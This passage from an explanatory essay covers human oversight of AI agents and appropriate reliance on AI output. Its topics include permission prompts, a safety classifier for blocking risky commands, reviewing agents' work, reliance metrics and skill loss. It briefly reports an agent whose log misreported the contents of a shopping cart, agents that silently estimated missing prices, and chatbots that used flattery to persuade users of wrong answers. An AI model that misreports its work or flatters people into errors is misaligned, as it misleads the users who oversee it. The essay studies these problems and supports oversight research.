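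One remedy is to ask users to approve fewer commands. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, reading a request takes ten seconds, and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands. They would spend about 20 hours reading for each dangerous command they stopped. If software asked only about the riskiest ten commands in every 1,000, and these included the dangerous one, that time would fall to about 12 minutes, even if users were no more attentive.

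In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier lets most actions run and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed, so using both would have stopped about 89.6%. But the testers knew they were in a test environment and had no projects of their own to protect, so their refusal rate may underestimate how careful people are when their own work is at risk.

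Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to these modes, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant permission requests, but points out that 11% of dangerous commands still get through. Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

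Standing rules are another way to reduce requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance that told an assistant when to act and when to ask during a simulated day of 18 actions. Such rules help only if they are narrow enough, because a broad rule removes the protection along with the interruptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Anthropic's coding agent had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any command.

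An approval request can also let users suggest an alternative instead of only answering yes or no. Participants in the research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted this option. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that organisations have a second person review especially consequential actions. This helps most if the second reviewer hasn't spent the day approving the same agent's requests.

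### Watching and interrupting

As people gain experience with Anthropic's coding agent, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts it.)

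Experienced users may have learned that stepping in when something looks wrong is a better use of time than approving every step. They may also be doing harder tasks, which need more correction. The data don't measure how many errors they missed, so a higher rate of interruption is weak evidence that they supervised effectively.

Users' reasons for interrupting an agent show what information they need. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. A progress display could help by showing what the agent is assuming and whether it is still making progress.

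The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, the coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). This saves users from having to watch for every decision, but only when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, which it won't do if it has confidently misread the request.

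Users find it difficult to keep watching an agent as it works. In the early study by Zhou and colleagues, six of the eight participants said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. These people had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often concentrated on the agent's behaviour instead of the website, so they could miss a manipulative design that the agent had also missed.

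Smaller tasks make live supervision less necessary. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents relatively small tasks, so they could choose not to watch and still review the results fairly easily. Dividing work this way has the same effect as reducing k, because each finished task is a natural place to check. Twelve of them worked at the same company, and developers elsewhere may delegate differently.

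### Reviewing the finished work

Reviewing an agent's work at the end avoids interruptions, but the user has to judge many steps at once. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, each with 12 people. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at the same time and could read the agent's steps and see screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

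The agent's account was sometimes wrong too. When one participant ordered a pizza, the log listed three items as added to the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. A reviewer therefore needs evidence other than the agent's description, such as the cart itself.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements together with the agent's assumptions (for example, that the family wouldn't bring guests).

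| | Flowchart | Answer with links | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged wrong answers correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged right answers correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, even though a reasonable process can still include a mistake such as a wrong price.

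In the third study, a new interface combined the requirements and assumptions with easier access to the details. Participants found errors faster than with the original display but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The interface reduced c without clearly increasing d, and could lead people to stop checking too soon.

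*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates how thoroughly people think they have checked, what they do to check, and whether they find and fix the defect. The distinction matters because an interface can make people more confident without improving the work. The paper's experiment includes programming tasks with obvious defects, silent defects and no defects, so that the researchers can compare people's confidence with what they fixed.

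### Delegating some tasks and not others

A user can also decide not to give the agent a task. That choice depends on the kind of task, because the same agents can be reliable at one kind and unreliable at another. Between 1 August and 18 October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users, as EconoTimes reports.

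Suppose each task would take a researcher three hours by hand (m = 180), and reviewing the agent's work takes an hour (c = 60). If the review always detects failure, and the researcher then does the task by hand, delegating takes an average of

c + (1 − p)m

Delegating takes an expected 98 minutes at a 79% success rate and 195 minutes at 25%, so the researcher should delegate the monitoring but write the serving code by hand. In general, delegating saves time if the success rate p is greater than c/m, where c is the time a delegated attempt takes and m is the time the task takes by hand. In this example, c/m is 33%.

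A change in review time can reverse this result. If automated tests cut the review of the serving code to 30 minutes, delegating it would take 165 minutes, less than the three hours needed by hand. If confirming that the agent had missed nothing in a training run took two and a half hours of going through the records, delegating the monitoring would take 188 minutes, longer than monitoring it by hand. A researcher might still accept the agent's monitoring unchecked, but only where a missed problem would do little damage.

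These success rates describe the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate. The company cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents over time. Some of the rise in the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, from 23% in March to 46% in October, could therefore reflect better choices about what to delegate rather than more capable agents. Other teams would need their own records of success and review time for each kind of task.

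## How much reliance on model output is appropriate

A user who delegates sensibly will sometimes accept bad work. Suppose the badge maker's formulas are now right 95% of the time. A user who accepts 100 of them unchecked lets five errors through and loses 300 minutes to them. Checking all 100 also takes 300 minutes. The user then spends 40 minutes repairing the four errors they find and loses 60 to the one they miss, for a total of 400. Accepting the formulas unchecked is the better policy, although it lets through five times as many errors.

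In the cost model, appropriate reliance is the policy with the lowest expected cost, given what the user could know at the time. Fok and Weld similarly distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. Accepting a formula that turns out to be wrong is a mistake when judged by outcome, but may have been the right choice when judged by strategy.

Whether accepting output unchecked is overreliance depends partly on what the user could know. If all five errors are in date formulas, and the badge maker has already seen several of those fail, accepting another date formula unchecked is probably overreliance. It isn't overreliance if the wrong formulas look just like the right ones.

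### How researchers define appropriate reliance

Experimenters commonly define appropriate reliance as following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By this standard, the badge maker overrelies on the system for five of every 100 formulas, and could reduce that number only by spending more time than the errors waste.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) explains appropriate reliance in terms of trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. It also needs good resolution, which means rising and falling enough as the system's ability changes. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

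Calibrated trust helps users estimate how likely an output is to be right, but that estimate alone doesn't determine what they should do. Two people may both correctly believe that a formula has a 95% chance of being right. The one making badges should accept it, while the one running a payroll, where an error wastes ten hours, should check it. Lee and See allow for this when they say that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. People may trust a system and still not use it because engaging it takes too much effort.

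Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure what people do with advice. A person first answers alone, then sees the AI system's answer and may switch. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where the two disagree, because when they agree nobody can tell whose judgment the person relied on. They calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
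- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

A perfect score is 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues expect hardly anyone to reach it, because some of an AI system's errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often each side is right in each kind of case. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI. The appropriate level is whatever the ideal decision-maker's level would be. The framework then divides the person's shortfall into two parts:

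reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

R is the ideal decision-maker's score and B is the person's. Rᵐ is the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as this person does. Δ is how much the ideal decision-maker gains over always following either the AI or the person's own judgment, whichever is better on average. Reliance loss therefore comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

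### Where the measures disagree

Suppose a clerk decides whether expense claims are valid, then sees an AI system's opinion. They disagree on 100 claims. Each claim is either valid or not, so one of them is always right:

| | AI right | Clerk right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 domestic claims | 70 | 10 |
| 20 foreign-currency claims | 5 | 15 |

The best policy is to follow the AI on domestic claims and keep one's own answer on foreign ones, which gets 85 claims right. Always following the AI gets 75 right, so Δ is 10. The next table compares the losses of four clerks who start with the same answers but respond to the advice differently. Losses are in numbers of claims, before dividing by Δ.

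| Clerk's policy | Right | RAIR | RSR | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI on domestic claims only | 85 | 93% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow the AI | 75 | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Follow the AI on 80 claims chosen at random | 65 | 80% | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| Follow the AI on half the domestic claims | 55 | 47% | 80% | 30 | 0 |

Even the best clerk accepts 10 of the 25 wrong suggestions, for an RSR of only 60%. The sceptical clerk in the last row has a higher RSR. This clerk gets 20 fewer claims right than the clerk who always follows the AI, but would score higher on a simple average of the two rates (63% to 50%), because the average gives the 25 cases where the AI is wrong as much weight as the 75 where it is right. Schemmer and colleagues report the rates separately, which avoids this misleading ranking but doesn't show which clerk did better.

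The clerk who chooses at random whether to follow the AI follows it just as often as the best clerk does. Advising this clerk to trust the AI more or less would not help. The clerk needs to know that the AI is weak on foreign claims.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose that reliance is appropriate if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Only the first clerk meets this standard. If the AI's errors were spread evenly over both kinds of claim and there were no other way to spot them, nobody could meet it, even though always following the AI would be the best strategy.

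Both measures assume that the person has already judged every case alone. That is reasonable for a clerk or a radiologist who would do so anyway, but the badge maker would have to spend the 20 minutes that the system was supposed to save. Guo and colleagues' method could account for this time by subtracting it from the score, but RAIR and RSR have no way to include it.

Researchers haven't settled on how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which ten used the common definition, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' rates, and two used a third approach that asks whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. These measures can classify the same behaviour differently. If a person and an AI system both give the same wrong answer and the person sticks to it, the common definition counts this as overreliance,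 while Schemmer and colleagues' rates exclude it.

The apparent cause of poor decisions can depend on how reliance is measured. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. The original paper suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, rather than raise or lower their overall trust.

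Their reanalysis of a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them. Participants in almost every condition would have done better by always following the AI.

### How well people do with AI advice

In older experiments, AI usually helped people, but people with AI often did worse than the AI would have alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

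Whether people and an AI did better together depended on which was better alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one research team that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

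Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how much such judgment has to achieve. Rewritten with Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, and assuming that the person and the AI make errors independently, it is:

accuracy = hq + h(1 − q) × RSR + (1 − h)q × RAIR

If a person working alone is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the person's accuracy with the AI's advice is 0.48 + 0.12 × RSR + 0.32 × RAIR. RSR is the share of their right answers that the person keeps when the AI wrongly disagrees, and RAIR is the share of the AI's correct advice that they accept when their own answer was wrong. A person with an RSR of 70% needs a RAIR of about 74% to match the AI alone.

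Many people accept far less. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, their RSR was 72% but their RAIR was only 30%. When the words that most influenced the AI were highlighted, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR barely changed. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, although its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 86%. If participants without explanations had behaved the same way with ordinary reviews, they would have been right about 65% of the time, according to the formula, which is 21 points below the AI.

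Newer models have made this gap important in medicine. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave 97 clinicians difficult written cases of kidney disease. About half, chosen at random, saw GPT-5's suggested diagnoses after giving their own.

| | Correct diagnosis among the top three |
|---|---|
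| Clinicians without AI | 37.2% |
| Clinicians with GPT-5's suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

Clinicians started out wrong in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right, and they corrected 85 of these, for a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 48%. They were much better at keeping correct answers, as only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the clinician saw an incorrect suggestion.

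These clinicians relied on GPT-5 too little, judging by the results, but it is less clear whether they should have known to rely on it more. Two fifths of the assisted group had never used a language model, and a doctor with no record of a system's past diagnoses has good reason to be careful. The cases were also tidier than real ones, because someone had already gathered the relevant facts around a single diagnosis.

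People who know less about a subject may gain more from a model's advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students in which 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* finds that model suggestions improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

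In other studies, experts have followed bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists may have trusted the later suggestions because the first ten were correct.

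Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also corrected wrong advice less than half the time. They corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Why people misjudge when to rely on AI

To decide whether to accept an answer, people need some idea of how likely they are to do better themselves. Psychologists call such judgments of one's own knowledge and thinking metacognition. People who overestimate their ability tend to reject good advice. AI can also distort how people judge their own ability.

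Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the study's AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of questions without AI but only 6% when they could ask it for advice.

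Later experiments added financial incentives. In one, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only with at least a 50% chance of being right. Participants with AI declined 2% of questions and answered 17% correctly, losing about six cents per question. Their confidence averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for those without AI.

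The payments helped a little. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, requests for advice fell from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People hardly ever declined, whether the advice appeared automatically or they had to ask for it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But participants had to judge it by what they knew about AI in general. GPT-5.5 and other leading models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to those models might reasonably have expected good answers. The rise in confidence is harder to defend among participants who couldn't check what the AI told them.

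In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgment. They gave people reasoning problems in which the intuitive answer is often wrong, and secretly varied the AI's accuracy. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the three experiments had 1,372 participants, who performed better with accurate advice and worse with faulty advice than they did without AI. Consulting the AI raised their confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. Rewards for accuracy did not remove the harm from faulty advice.

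*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect persisted after they no longer had the AI. Telling people whether they were right reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

A chatbot can argue fluently for its answer and respond to doubts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI were substantially more persuasive than a plain statement of its answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. People also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% compared with 65%). These results don't show that fluent language was the cause, since a conversation also contains more arguments than a bare answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*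 calls it plausible that fluent models make doctors more inclined to accept automated advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

**Effort now and losses later.** Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to overrely when a mistake would matter to them, such as one in an email to their boss. When the loss would occur matters too. If formulas are right 90% of the time, the badge maker should spend three minutes checking each one to avoid the risk of losing an hour later. But even a fairly mild preference for the present can make skipping the check seem better. This happens if an hour next week feels like less than about 48 minutes today.

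### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can use an AI system's answer, for example by making them answer first. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list it among the few methods that have improved reliance, along with second opinions and explanations that people can reason through. They list example-based explanations, highlighted features and displays of the AI's uncertainty as having no effect. Each of these findings comes from only a few studies, and the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments had no expertise in the task.

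*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In the example where the person is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, raising RSR by ten points improves accuracy by 1.2 points, but a four-point fall in RAIR would cancel this gain. If the AI were right only half the time, the same increase in RSR would offset a fall in RAIR of up to 15 points. Experiments that use many wrong AI answers to study overreliance may therefore make cognitive forcing look more useful than it would be with an accurate system.

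Forcing also takes time, and people may dislike it, as participants did in the experiments that Miller cites. Requiring the badge maker to write a formula before seeing the AI's would take the whole 20 minutes of manual work. Forcing makes more sense for a doctor, who can often form a first opinion quickly and needs to keep that ability.

Reflective questions take less effort. An interface might ask "Which rows could this formula get wrong?" before the user accepts it. Sarkar has proposed a related idea, "provocations", short texts beside an output that criticise it or suggest alternatives. Suppose formulas are right 95% of the time, the badge maker would otherwise accept them all, and a provocation takes half a minute to read. Under the cost model, the provocation is worth showing only if it helps the user find at least one in five errors. With ten hours at stake, one in 50 would be enough.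 These thresholds don't count the time people would waste doubting correct formulas, so a provocation that names a specific risk, such as missing middle names, is likely to be better than a general call to think critically.

A second person can help without judging the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI system answer separately, and another person breaks the tie if they disagree. If each person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the procedure is about 74% accurate. Accuracy would be only 66% if one person received the advice, kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong 70% of the time (RSR), and switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right 30% of the time (RAIR). But the procedure needs a second person for 44% of cases, and using the AI alone would be more accurate in this example.

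### Finding out whether the answer was right

People may need to learn how often the AI is right before any of these methods can help much. Jones and colleagues had people answer 30 reasoning questions, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. After each conversation, only some participants learned the correct answer.

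| | Persuaded by a consistently right assistant | Persuaded by a consistently wrong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they could tell good assistants from bad ones after a few conversations. Their reliance started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors, so without feedback, an assistant's wrong answers did not reduce it. The participants in the first experiment were students answering questions they found difficult, so experts might notice a bad assistant without feedback.

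Missing feedback may also explain some of the disappointing results in older experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. Only ten included a condition in which people learned whether they had been right. Among results with AI explanations, the human and AI together did better than the stronger of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations when people got feedback, and worse by 0.31 when they didn't. Explanations may be more useful to people who can find out which ones accompany wrong answers. However, no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern.

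In ordinary work, nobody supplies the correct answer, but the badge maker could get some feedback by checking one formula in ten at random. At 95% accuracy, this adds only about six seconds per formula on average. After 200 formulas, they would have checked 20 and found about one error, or about four if accuracy had fallen to 80%. Random checks therefore take little time and can reveal a large change in accuracy, but they are slow to reveal a small one.

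### When someone else pays for the error

A user who can leave a colleague to deal with an error has less reason to check for it. Suppose formulas are right 90% of the time, and a faulty one wastes 15 minutes of the badge maker's time and 45 minutes of a colleague's. The average costs in minutes are:

| | Cost to the badge maker | Cost to both |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | 1.5 | 6 |
| Check, then repair if necessary | 4.1 | 5 |

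Accepting the output is better for the badge maker, but checking it would be better for the badge maker and the colleague combined. More skill or better information wouldn't solve this, because the badge maker is already making the best choice for themselves. Even with the tool that lists blank rows in half a minute, checking wouldn't quite be worthwhile for them. It would save the colleague a lot of time, but the badge maker would still have to spend ten minutes on each repair to avoid losing 15.

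One reply is that the model can include the colleague's time in L. An employer could then make the badge maker's decision reflect the full loss, for instance by having the badge maker do most of the reprinting. Checking would become worthwhile for the badge maker only if they had to spend at least 48 of the 60 minutes themselves. The employer could also require the check, or pay someone else to do it.

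Adding up the errors doesn't show whom they affect. The clerk who always follows the AI on disputed expense claims corrects 75 mistakes but gives 25 people a wrong decision that the clerk would have got right alone. Although there are fewer errors overall, those 25 people may fairly object that the clerk abandoned a correct judgment. Schemmer and colleagues similarly think it matters ethically whether an AI system led someone to abandon a right answer or merely failed to correct a wrong one.

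The objection is stronger when the harm is serious and the person harmed had no say. A user can accept a 5% error rate in their own holiday plans, but a doctor can't accept it on a patient's behalf simply because checking takes too long. Minutes are also a poor measure of the harm from a missed cancer. An organisation can deal with part of this by first setting a limit on errors, then letting users choose the quickest policy within it. If no more than 2% of formulas may contain an undetected error, a user whose formulas are right 95% of the time has to check them, which leaves errors in about 1%. The cost model can't determine what the limit should be or who gets to set it, because those are moral and political questions.

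### Losing the skill that checking needs

People who rarely do a task themselves may become worse at spotting a model's errors in it. So the level of reliance that works best today could lead to worse decisions next year.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns against treating all the evidence it reviews as proof of lost skill. In a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, people reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. These reports don't show that they had become less able to think critically. They may have sensibly saved their effort for other work.

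Randomised trials give better evidence of short-term effects. According to the same review, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that after brief AI assistance with mathematics and reading, people gave up sooner and did worse on their own. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, though how they used the AI seemed to matter. An earlier study found neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting benefit.

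*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the middle one. People asked for help more often when it cost less, as the cost model would predict. Those who asked did worse after the AI was gone. How much people kept reasoning on their own while they had access was more closely related to their later skill than how often they asked. The paper suggests that interfaces could encourage a first attempt or give partial hints. Cognitive forcing might therefore help preserve skills even where it slows the immediate task.

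Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in people's practice records were associated with slower improvement, except among those who had reached elite competitions. People chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the slower improvement may reflect less motivated programmers using it more. Better evidence is scarce, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), because records of everyday AI use cover millions of interactions but seldom include measures of learning, while the experiments that measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

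The cost model can include a loss of skill as a fall in d, the chance that a check finds an error. Suppose the badge maker also prepares payroll formulas, where an error wastes ten hours, and 95% of each kind of formula are right. If months of accepting badge formulas unchecked reduced d from 80% to 50%, the average time lost per checked payroll formula would rise from 9.4 minutes to about 18. Checking a badge formula takes one minute more overall than accepting it. If checking eight badge formulas for every payroll formula were enough to keep the skill, it would save about as much time as it took.

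Nobody knows how much practice is enough, or how quickly the skill fades, so these numbers can only illustrate the trade-off. The calculation also ignores that some people value being able to do the work themselves, and that a profession needs experts to train newcomers. Those people and the profession could both suffer even if every user chose the most efficient policy for their own work.

Users may also not notice that they have become worse at checking. If 95% of formulas are right, someone who checks 100 formulas and catches 80% of the errors finds four on average. If they start catching only 50%, they find two or three. Unless they realise that they are missing more errors, they will conclude that the system is now right about 97% of the time, and may check even less.
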